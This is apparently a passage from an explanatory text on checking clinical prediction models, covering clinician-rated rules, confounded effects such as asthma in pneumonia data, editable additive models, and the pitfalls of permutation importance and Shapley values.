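Merry and colleagues aimed to show that people can explain the whole model, not to test whether it makes clinical sense, and they point out that a fully explainable model can still be wrong about the world. A team could adapt their method by writing and dating the claims before anyone fits the model, and adding the evidence afterward.

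### Asking clinicians without showing them the answer

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, found a way to collect clinical knowledge quickly and without this hindsight. They used the records of 24,508 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, with 17 features per patient. An algorithm built many small decision trees to predict death in hospital, turned their branches into rules, and kept the 126 that helped prediction most. Each rule defines a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and a poor coma score.

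Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then rated each group's risk relative to all the patients, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They did not see how many patients in the group had died. The task took them 41 minutes on average, far less than reviewing thousands of cases would have taken. Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the actual death rate, then subtracted one rank from the other. In the most extreme case, a rule ranked 49 places higher in risk by the clinicians' ratings than by the death rate.

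The two rankings broadly agreed, so the researchers examined the 12 rules with the largest disagreements. One rule used the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which a low score means that a patient barely responds. Patients with the lowest scores died less often than clinicians expected. The database recorded the lowest possible score for every patient with a breathing tube, because staff could not assess them. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. The researchers could see from the clinicians' ratings that something was wrong, but they needed the database's maintainers to confirm the reason. A team that writes expectations therefore needs someone who knows how the data were recorded.

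Two more disagreements concerned a ratio that measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Clinicians rated patients with a high ratio as low risk, but the data did not support them. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The rules split patients at about 337 and 342, so every patient with a filled-in value fell just below the cutoff. Almost all of those patients had no breathing tube, whereas about 60% of the patients with a real measurement had one. The rules that selected high ratios were therefore in effect selecting patients on breathing tubes, which made the ratio a care-process feature instead of a sign of disease. These patients died more often (13%, against 4.6% of those with an equally good ratio and no tube).

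A list of important features would not have exposed this. The oxygen ratio ranked first both in a model that predicted deaths and in one that predicted the clinicians' ratings, but for different reasons. Leaving the breathing tube out of the original data did not help either, because Gennatas and colleagues could predict with 97% accuracy which patients had one from the other features. The insurance expectation has the same problem, since a model without an insurance entry may still infer insurance from the rest of the record.

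Gennatas and colleagues attribute six of the 12 disagreements to misjudgments by the clinicians, who overrated the danger of old age in otherwise stable patients and underrated that of high urea or bilirubin levels in the blood. Three others involved low coma scores, which the faulty coding may also have affected. Disagreement between experts and data therefore shows where to look, but not which side is wrong. The method also covers only patterns that the algorithm has already proposed, so unlike written expectations, it cannot reveal that a model ignores something important.

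If the decision were made on arrival, the study's data would also fail an expectation that every feature be available by then. Each measurement was the worst value from the first 24 hours, and the features for cancer and AIDS came from codes the hospital assigned at discharge. A doctor would often know about a patient's cancer on arrival, but the recorded feature would not yet exist.

### Why a surprising sign does not prove a fault

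A model's weight for a feature describes how the feature helps to predict the outcome alongside the model's other features. It is not an estimate of what would happen if someone changed that feature in a patient. The direction can even reverse when the model gains another feature, as an invented example about flu vaccination shows:

| Patients | Vaccinated | Died | Not vaccinated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
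| Under 65 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 27 (3%) |
| 65 and over | 900 | 108 (12%) | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 1,000 | 42 (4.2%) |

A model without age would associate vaccination with higher risk, because older people are more likely to have had the vaccine, but adding age would reverse the association. Both associations would be correct for the same 2,000 patients, so an expectation about direction should specify which other features stay fixed.

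Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, use simulated patients, whose true causes of kidney disease they chose, to demonstrate the problem. In the simulation, smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Old age and diabetes also cause kidney disease, and patients with diabetes receive insulin, which does not harm the kidneys. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. It performed well on 100,000 new ones, with an AUC of 0.80 and predicted risks that matched the actual rates. They then measured how much the model relied on each of its four features.

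Three of the results would alarm a clinician. Smoking mattered least, because the model already had the patient's blood pressure as an input. Insulin mattered most, because the model had no input for diabetes and used insulin as a proxy. A doctor who concluded that insulin raises the risk and stopped prescribing it would harm patients. Older patients got a lower predicted risk, because both old age and kidney disease put people in hospital in the simulation, so a young person in hospital was more likely to be there because of kidney disease. This age pattern was accurate for hospital patients but would mislead anyone who applied the model to the general population.

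Carriero and colleagues conclude that an unexpected direction does not necessarily mean a model works badly. They add that this applies as much to a simple regression as to an unreadable model, because the assumptions needed for a causal reading usually hold for at most one feature. A simulation cannot show how often real models behave this way, and only some surprising relationships hold up in later patients.

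As with the asthma pattern, whether a pattern is acceptable often depends on the model's intended use. Caruana's pneumonia model also predicted lower risk for patients with a history of heart disease or an obstructed airway, which again suits an insurer's forecast but not a treatment decision. A hospital could use the same model to find patients who still do badly under ordinary care and might need extra care. When an expectation fails, the team should therefore ask what produces the pattern and whether acting on the predictions would remove it.

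### Does a feature have to make clinical sense at all?

Some researchers would put much less weight on clinical sense. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call for rigorous validation on patients from the same source and from elsewhere, and caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Medical history partly supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible on the theory that this would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. A team that rejected every feature without an accepted mechanism might lose accurate predictions, and so miss diagnoses, because of untested beliefs. The clinicians' six misjudgments in intensive care are a small-scale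 example of the same risk.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using models that people can read in the first place. *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one of her examples, in which an image model's heat map for the label "Siberian husky" highlights sensible parts of the dog, but the map for "transverse flute" looks almost identical. An explanation added to an unreadable model can therefore look as convincing for an absurd answer as for a correct one.

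Both sides distrust such explanations, but they disagree less about checking a whole model than about explaining single predictions. According to Cinà and colleagues' 2025 article, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation techniques can help describe a model in general but object to using them for individual patients. Cinà and colleagues reject the idea that developers must choose between validation and explanation. They suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins, because trials are slow and expensive.

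Validation can also miss faults that the test data share with the training data. Gennatas and colleagues removed the rules on which clinicians and data disagreed most. The model then performed worse on a random 30% of the original records, which contained the same coding errors as the training data. It performed better on the same patients' records after the maintainers had rebuilt the database, and on new patients from the following four years. A team that had looked only at the random test set would have kept the faulty rules. Performance fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, so clinical agreement was an imperfect guide too. All the patients came from one hospital.

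Validating a model on data from elsewhere would probably reveal a coding error peculiar to one database, but it would not reveal a pattern that every hospital shares, and the pneumonia records already came from 78 hospitals. A trial in which the model guided real decisions could reveal such a pattern, but only by exposing patients to the harm, and it might still miss it. If a model doubled the death rate from 5% to 10% in a group that made up 2% of patients, the overall death rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, which few trials could detect.

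Demanding a known mechanism for every feature is therefore too strict, since repeated success in different hospitals and later years is also a reason to expect a relationship to last. But good performance does not justify relying on a feature when the team knows why it predicts the outcome and that this reason will no longer hold in use. External validation should also recheck which features the model relies on because, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* points out, a model could keep its accuracy in a new setting while relying on different features.

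## Models that can be read directly

Once a team has written its clinical expectations, it can check many of them by looking at the model, provided the model is additive. An additive model's score is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature or pair of features, and a reviewer can plot and read every one:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

In a model that predicts death, E[*y*] is the probability of death, *p*, and *g* converts it into log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The constant *b*₀ sets the baseline risk. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each *f*ⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of features, which reviewers usually read as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs, in which every curve is a straight line. Unlike a straight line, a curve can show that very low and very high white blood cell counts are both dangerous.

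The height of a curve is the amount the model adds to a patient's log odds of death. An increase of 1 in height multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For a patient with a baseline risk of 10%, a height of +0.35 raises the risk to about 13.6%, and a height of −0.27 lowers it to about 7.8%.

### How boosting draws the curves

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds each feature's curve from many tiny decision trees, thousands in total. *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a documentation page for the open-source software package InterpretML, describes the procedure. All the curves start flat. The algorithm takes one feature, such as age, and looks for a cutoff that separates patients whose risk the model currently underestimates from those whose risk it overestimates. It raises the curve slightly on one side of the cutoff and lowers it slightly on the other. Then it moves to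 the next feature, and after the last one it starts again. Each adjustment is so small that the order of the features hardly matters. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for age add up to a single staircase-shaped curve.

Caruana explains that after the algorithm fits the curves for individual features, it freezes them, ranks the possible pairs of features by how well they match the remaining errors, and fits surfaces for as many of the top pairs as the user wants. The algorithm also repeats the fitting on many random samples of the patients. Each final curve is the average of the curves fitted to these samples, and the spread among them gives the error bars.

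### The pneumonia model, curve by curve

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the main pneumonia database, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had a curve for each feature and terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. Its AUC on the test patients was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two kinds of tree-based model that are too complex to read. Much of the gain over logistic regression probably came from finer detail in age and the laboratory values. Medical experts had cut these into ranges for the regression, and the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it received the same ranges.

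Two curves show a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, which should worry a reviewer. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) measured these effects in the same database, adjusting for the other recorded features. The odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain and 18% lower with chronic lung disease, close to the 20% for asthma. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma and recommend investigating before removing or editing the two curves.

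The curve for blood urea nitrogen agrees with medical knowledge where values were measured. Risk is low below 30 and higher from 50 to 200, and high values can indicate kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding in the gut. But most patients are recorded as zero, the code for a missing or normal value. Their low risk probably reflects doctors' decisions not to order the test. If a hospital began testing everyone, healthy patients would move from zero to around 15, where the algorithm had fitted the curve to other patients.

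Heart rate is a more extreme case. The curve is high at rates of 10–30 and 125–200 but nearly flat between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues found that the database contained no heart rates in that middle range. It stored 0 for 91% of patients, apparently including everyone with a normal rate. The curve still gives a value for a heart rate of 80, but no patient's outcome supports it. If a hospital entered real heart rates, the model would use this unsupported part of the curve for most of its patients. Caruana and colleagues recommend showing a histogram of the patients under each curve, which would help a reviewer notice the missing data sooner.

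The curve for age is flat up to 50, rises slowly to 66, then climbs steeply, with small jumps at 67 and 86, before falling above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement, which changes people's insurance and how readily they seek care. The jump at 86 may mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it may be an artifact of the fitting. They think the drop above 100 is probably not real, because there are few patients over 95 and the error bars are consistent with a flat line. But it could be real if people who reach 100 are unusually robust.

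Some effects appear only in the terms for pairs of features. Cancer raises the risk of death overall, but the surface for age and cancer shows that it raises the risk most in the youngest adults, probably because they have had cancer since childhood.

### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number, which can change the shape of the curve relating that measurement to risk. In an invented example, untreated risk rises smoothly with creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and reaches 12% at a level of 3.5. If doctors treat everyone above 3.5 and the treatment cuts risk by a third, the recorded risk will be 12% just below the threshold and 8% just above it. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the sudden drop becomes a hump. Lengerich and colleagues simulated several versions of this process and got both the drop and the hump.

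They then searched for the same shapes in the pneumonia data and in three databases that together cover about three decades of intensive care at one Boston hospital. To test a jump, they replaced it with a short sloping line and measured how much worse the curve fitted the outcomes. They also looked for humps, but not for valleys, because a valley usually marks the healthy range.

In all three Boston databases, the risk of death fell once blood sodium passed 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest database, which also recorded treatments, risk peaked at creatinine levels of 3–5 and then dropped. Continuous dialysis use rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6, and fluid and electrolyte replacement increased at high sodium levels. Risk also jumped at certain ages. The jumps at 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the decades, while the one at 80 remained.

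A model with these curves could direct treatment away from the patients who benefit from it most. This is the same problem as in the asthma example, but it occurs within a single laboratory value. The treatment records support this explanation but don't prove it, and Lengerich and colleagues say prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause. They also warn that some jumps in the curves may come from sparse data.

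### Redrawing a curve

The simplest repair is to delete a curve. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one removes its effect without changing the model's average score for those patients. A reviewer can also redraw part of a curve or require that it never fall as the feature's value increases. In the second case, the software finds the closest curve that meets this requirement, giving more weight to values that many patients share. For example, if the curve's height is 0.30 at age 99, based on 90 patients, and 0.20 at age 101, based on 10 patients, both heights become the weighted average, 0.29.

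*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors make such edits with a mouse. It recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, shows which patients the edit affects, and keeps a log in which users can record their reasons. A physician and three researchers used it on the pneumonia model. They replaced the jump at 86 with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, raised the predicted risk of patients over 100 to that of slightly younger patients, and removed the effect of asthma.

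In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit for those over 100 affected 28 people and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two extra errors. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. A reviewer can't judge whether an edit was wise from overall accuracy, because even a harmful edit to such a small group would barely change it.

Editing a second model, which was built from the records of 26,564 children to predict treatment for sepsis, took considerable judgment. Predicted risk dipped at temperatures of 103–104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down, and the physician flattened the dip. For fast breathing, the physician required that risk never fall as the rate rose. This kept a plateau at moderately fast rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't need sepsis treatment. A straight line would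 also have prevented any fall in risk, but it would have erased the plateau. Editing the curves could not correct for the label, which recorded whether a child had received treatment for sepsis rather than whether the child had sepsis.

People also disagree about what needs editing. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model that scored applicants with almost no debt as slightly worse risks. Five thought the pattern made sense, but two of them removed it anyway. One participant also worried that anyone can now draw in whatever relationship they like. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards cannot prevent bias or deliberate manipulation.

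### When correlated features share an effect

An edit can remove a fault from one curve and leave it in another. Suppose a database has one entry for a history of asthma and another for using an inhaler, and both mark exactly the same patients. These patients die less often, and an accurate model lowers their log odds by 0.4. Several models can do this equally well:

| How the model was fitted | Asthma curve | Inhaler curve | Total effect | Total after deleting the asthma curve |
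|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features take turns | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Best feature first, asthma chosen | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Best feature first, inhaler chosen | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Asthma left out of the data | None | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Deleting the asthma curve solves the problem only in the second row. In the third, a reviewer would see a flat asthma curve and conclude that the model ignored asthma. Real features overlap less completely, but the pneumonia model has separate curves for asthma, chronic lung disease and wheezing, so deleting the asthma curve may leave part of the effect in the other two.

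Caruana advises developers to keep suspect features in the data during training and edit the curves afterward, because if a feature such as asthma is left out, other features take over its effect and nobody can see it. Forcing a curve to rise during training can also hide a problem, since the algorithm may compensate through a correlated feature. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation therefore recommends forcing the rise after training. That adjustment changes only the feature's own curve, so if risk must rise with age for every patient, the developer also has to exclude any feature pairs that include age.

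### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even without edits, the curves depend on the fitting method. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared additive models without pairwise interactions on ten datasets. Four of the methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another, and on the pneumonia data their AUCs ranged only from 0.850 to 0.853. But their curves sometimes showed different relationships between a feature and the prediction.

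In one dataset, the intensive care data with the filled-in oxygen ratios, the explainable boosting machine showed a sharp drop in risk at the filled-in value, about 332, which would lead a reviewer to the fault. A model built from splines, which are smooth curves, could not represent the drop and instead distorted the risk curve over a wide range. A team using the spline model would have had nearly the same accuracy but might never have noticed the filled-in values.

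Tree-based curves have the opposite weakness. In the same data, they showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to treatment thresholds. But when the researchers replaced the patients' outcomes with artificial ones based on a smooth curve, the tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, so at least part of the original pattern may come from the method. Lengerich and colleagues also used tree-based curves, so their treatment records are better evidence of threshold effects than the jumps alone.

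Methods that choose the best feature first can also hide an effect, as in the third row of the table. On a set of criminal justice records, Chang and colleagues found that a boosting machine that chose features this way showed little or no effect of race, while one that used each feature in turn showed a much larger effect with almost the same accuracy. Since February 2024, InterpretML's default settings have included some steps that choose the best feature first, and according to its documentation, the curves may differ from those of earlier versions. A reviewer should record the software version and settings along with the curves, and ideally compare two fitting methods.

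Models that can be read directly may also be less accurate. On the intensive care data, a random forest, which averages many large trees, had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.834 for the explainable boosting machine. This was the largest such gap among the ten datasets. On three others, a model too complex to read also did better, but by at most 1.1 percentage points. Including pairs of features might have narrowed these gaps.

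### Which details of a curve are real?

The usual error bars can be far too narrow to help a reviewer decide whether a bump deserves attention. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, tested them on simulated data with known curves. The 95% intervals calculated by refitting the model on 250 random resamples contained the true value only 29% to 51% of the time.

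Their alternative changes how the trees combine. An ordinary boosting machine adds each new tree to the sum of the earlier ones, whereas theirs keeps a running average. After *b* rounds, the curve is

*f*_b = ((*b* − 1)/*b*) *f*_(b−1) + (*λ*/*b*) *t*_b

where *t*_b is the newest tree and *λ* sets the size of its contribution. With enough rounds the average settles down, and Fang and colleagues prove that with enough data its error follows a bell curve whose width they can calculate without refitting. In the simulations, the new intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. They were also five to seven times as wide as the old ones, and the predictions themselves were somewhat less accurate.

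With such intervals, a reviewer can test whether a feature contributes anything and see whether a flat line would fit within the interval around a surprising bend. Widening the intervals by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2) shows where the curve would probably fall if someone collected new data and trained the model again. That would help a reviewer check whether the drop in risk above age 100 is likely to reappear.

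The method does not yet cover the pneumonia model. Its theory applies to numerical outcomes with constant variance, and Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, and pairs of features to future work. The theory also assumes that the true curves have no jumps and that no two features carry nearly the same information. It therefore offers the least support for testing jumps and overlapping features, the two problems that most need it. No interval can show whether an effect, such as that of asthma, comes from the disease or from the care patients received.

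### Too many curves to read

A doctor can read 56 plots in an afternoon, but Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmission had 4,456 terms, and they did not try to present it in full. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues limited their model in advance to at most 80 single-feature curves and 20 feature pairs. An algorithm selected these from 1,423 features, using data from 15,589 intensive care stays at a German hospital. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then agreed on reasons for exclusion, discussed every curve and removed the problematic ones. The final model used 67 features.

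The final model's AUC was 0.680, compared with 0.665 for a boosted-tree model too complex to read and 0.652 for the full model with all 1,423 curves. The full model did better on a second measure, which depends on how many flagged patients returned to intensive care or died, scoring 0.151 against the final model's 0.119. The margins of error overlap on both measures, so the results do not show whether using fewer curves reduced accuracy.

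Selecting features before anyone reads the curves also conflicts with Caruana's advice to train on everything first, because a remaining feature may take over the effect of a removed one. The team can instead keep every curve and read the most important ones first, but the order depends on how they measure importance. Hegselmann and colleagues ranked curves by their average contribution across patients, which can hide a feature that matters for only a few. Caruana and colleagues suggest combining several measures, including the largest contribution a curve can make for any single patient.

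## Patient records: measuring reliance in models that cannot be read

Many models built on patient records, such as neural networks and boosted trees that combine several features at once, have no curves to read. Teams choose them because they are often more accurate. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), boosted trees predicted better than both linear models and neural networks on three medical datasets, the largest of which covered 147,000 hospital procedures and 2,185 features. Other models are unreadable only because the vendor keeps the weights secret. In both cases, a team can still alter the input records and see how the predictions change.

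### Shuffling a feature, or setting it to one value

To measure permutation importance, a team takes a set of test records and shuffles one column, such as blood oxygen, so that each patient receives another patient's value. It then measures how much worse the predictions become. For *N* patients, the importance of feature *j* is

PI_j = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ^π)) − *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ)) ]

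where *f* is the model, *y*ᵢ is the patient's outcome, *x*ᵢ is the original record, and *x*ᵢ^π is the record after shuffling. *L* is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions such as the squared error.

The importance score has a size but no direction, so it cannot show whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk. It also measures how much shuffling a feature changes the model's accuracy, not how much it changes the predictions. Suppose a model has picked up random noise and adds a few points of risk for patients with certain insurers. Shuffling the insurance column would change many predictions without making them less accurate, so the importance score would be about zero even though insurance affects what patients are told.

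Partial dependence does show direction. The team sets a feature to the same value *v* in every record, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values:

PD_j(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* set to *v*)

For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, this gives two numbers. If the average predicted risk is lower when every patient has asthma than when none does, the model violates the expectation that asthma must not lower the risk. But an average can hide opposite effects. If a feature raises the predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the other half, the plot is flat. Plotting a separate line for each patient, called an individual conditional expectation curve, shows these differences.

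### Shapley values and the global ranking

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. In a clinical model, the features take the place of the employees, and the amount divided among them is the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known family of methods for calculating this division.

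Imagine revealing the patient's features to the model one at a time. Each new feature moves the expected prediction up or down, and the size of the move depends on which features came before it. A feature's Shapley value is its average move over all possible orders. With *d* features in the set *D*, the formula is

φ_j = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{j}} [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

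where *S* is a set of features already revealed and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

The number of sets doubles with every added feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so for most models, software estimates the values from a sample of sets. For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues developed an exact method, TreeExplainer, that is fast enough to run on a whole dataset.

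Each Shapley value belongs to one patient, so it is a local explanation. To get a global ranking, teams usually drop the signs and average over patients:

*I*_j = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |φ_j(*x*ᵢ)|

This average, like the one used to rank curves, can hide a feature that matters for only a few patients. Plotting one dot per patient keeps such an effect visible. Lundberg and colleagues plotted individual values this way to find risk factors for death that were strong but uncommon in the US population.

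### A worked example with two blood pressures

A model normally needs a value in every column, and the formula does not define the model's output when only some of the features are given. The two usual solutions can produce very different results.

Suppose a model calculates a risk score from a patient's systolic blood pressure, *x*₁, which is the peak pressure in each heartbeat. The patient's record also includes mean arterial pressure, *x*₂, which is the average over the heartbeat. Both features are normally distributed, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The model is *f* = 2*x*₁, so it does not use *x*₂. One patient has *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, so the score is 2. The average score is 0, so the two features' Shapley values for this patient must add up to 2.

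The conditional method fills in an unknown feature from patients who resemble this one on the known features. Among patients with *x*₂ = 1, the average *x*₁ is 0.9, so the expected score is 1.8. The interventional method, also called marginal, fills it in from all patients. The average *x*₁ is then 0, and so is the expected score.

| Known features | Expected score, conditional | Expected score, interventional |
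|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| *x*₂ only | 1.8 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

There are two possible orders. If *x*₁ comes first, it moves the score from 0 to 2 and leaves nothing for *x*₂, under either method. If *x*₂ comes first, the conditional method credits it with 1.8 and *x*₁ with the remaining 0.2, while the interventional method credits it with 0 and *x*₁ with 2. Averaging the two orders gives:

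- Conditional: φ₁ = (2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.1 and φ₂ = (0 + 1.8)/2 = 0.9
- Interventional: φ₁ = (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and φ₂ = (0 + 0)/2 = 0

The difference carries over into the global ranking. For any patient, the conditional values are 2*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂ and 0.9*x*₂. Their average sizes across the population are 1.00 and 0.72, while the interventional averages are 1.60 and 0.

So the conditional method gives almost half of this patient's score to a feature that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues show the same thing in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), using survey data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs.

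The interventional method gets the right answer here, but only by running the model on patients who could not exist. Suppose systolic pressure averages 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and mean pressure averages 90 with a standard deviation of 12. This patient's mean pressure is then 102. The method combines it with systolic pressures from the whole population, and about 18% of those are below 102, which is impossible because systolic pressure is the peak and cannot be lower than the mean. These records do no harm when the model is 2*x*₁ everywhere, but a tree-based model or a neural network may behave strangely on records unlike any it was trained on.

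Researchers have argued for both interventional and conditional values as the general choice. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, because interventional values describe the model and conditional values describe its training data. A check of feature reliance examines the model, so interventional values are the better starting point. Conditional values can still suggest that a model has information about a variable missing from its inputs, such as type of insurance. They cannot prove that the model uses age, for example, as a stand-in for insurance, because age may correlate with insurance and also be a legitimate predictor.

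Shapley values also depend on the comparison group. In an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, the method compares a man with a record full of zeros. His sex contributes 0 to the prediction if the database codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes them as 1, even though the model and its prediction are the same. Comparing him with a sample of real patients removes the problem. A team that reports Shapley values should therefore record both the comparison group and the method. As first published, TreeExplainer used a form of the conditional method by default.

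### Matching the measures to the expectations

The six forms of clinical expectation need different measures, and two of them need none of the three.

| Expectation | What to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of effect | Individual curves, with partial dependence as a summary | Some records in the calculation may be impossible |
| Shape or threshold | Partial dependence | The average can hide opposite effects |
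| Relative weight | Permutation importance or average Shapley values | Correlated features can inflate, share or hide importance |
| Absence of effect | Individual curves | Other features may carry the same information |
| Availability at prediction time | Time stamps in the records | The model's output cannot reveal it |
| Stability under irrelevant change | Predictions from both versions of the same records | The team has to think of the change first |

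A global ranking, the most common output of these tools, tests only the relative weight of features. A plot of Shapley values against a feature's values can suggest the direction and shape of its effect, but individual curves test both more directly.

### Predictions for impossible patients

Shuffling has the same weakness as interventional Shapley values. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model has to extrapolate for the pregnant men, whose records are far from any in its training data.

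Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten features of known weight, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks trained on these data, the correlated pair had higher permutation importance than three other features with the same true weight, and often ranked above a feature whose true weight was 20% larger. In linear models, the features ranked in the correct order.

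When a record lies far from all the training patients, each tree in a random forest returns the average outcome of whichever patients its cutoffs happen to group with that record. Shuffling a correlated feature creates many such records, so predictions change erratically even if the feature has no real effect on the outcome.

Shapley values can go wrong in the same way. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) examines a regression model of Boston house prices. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, property tax had a SHAP value of 448. The calculation included impossible houses, and the model predicted a price of about −1,000 for one of them. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, so the size of the problem depends on the model as well as on the correlations.

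Given this objection, a high score does not prove that a flexible model relies on a feature for real patients if the feature is closely correlated with others. The score still shows that the model responds to the feature on those strange records, which could matter if a typing error produced one. The objection mostly disappears when the features are nearly independent.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

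*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can tell from one patient's attributions if a small increase in a feature would raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature's value depends only on that feature's own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks. For such methods, if the type of model is flexible enough, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. In the worst case, the rule's sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

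A patient's SHAP value for a feature depends on what the model predicts for patients with very different feature values. In a model with only one feature, the SHAP value is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose that feature is creatinine, the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone with a level between 0.8 and 1.2, and the patient's level is 1.0. If the average predicted risk over all patients is 6%, the SHAP value is +4 percentage points. If the model predicts higher risks for patients with very different levels and the average is 15%, the SHAP value is −5 points. In both cases, a small change in this patient's creatinine would not change the prediction.

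A positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the predicted risk, and a value of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Without knowing more about the model, a team cannot use one patient's SHAP values to confirm that a feature raises, lowers or does not affect the predicted risk as expected.

But the theorem does not apply to linear models, for which the usual methods recover the model's behavior exactly. It also describes the worst case among all models of a type, so it does not show how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues looked for the problem in neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them clinical. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test, while simpler methods sometimes did better on the tabular data.

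The theorem is also about one patient's attributions, whereas a global check uses many patients. In the creatinine example, plotting every patient's SHAP value against their creatinine level would reproduce the model's whole curve, shifted up or down. This is not guaranteed for models with many interacting features.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing whether a model relies on a feature by changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. Their example is a group of ten features in a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A computer can do this quickly for most models of patient records. The same approach showed that the invented pneumonia model relied on the scanner.

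### Methods that disagree, and models that deceive

Two explanation methods can also rank the same model's features differently. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's predictions for slightly altered copies of the patient's record. They used random forests trained on four public health datasets and compared how the two methods ordered the top five features for each patient. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the average was 0.66 for early diabetes, 0.46 for cesarean sections, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic eye disease.

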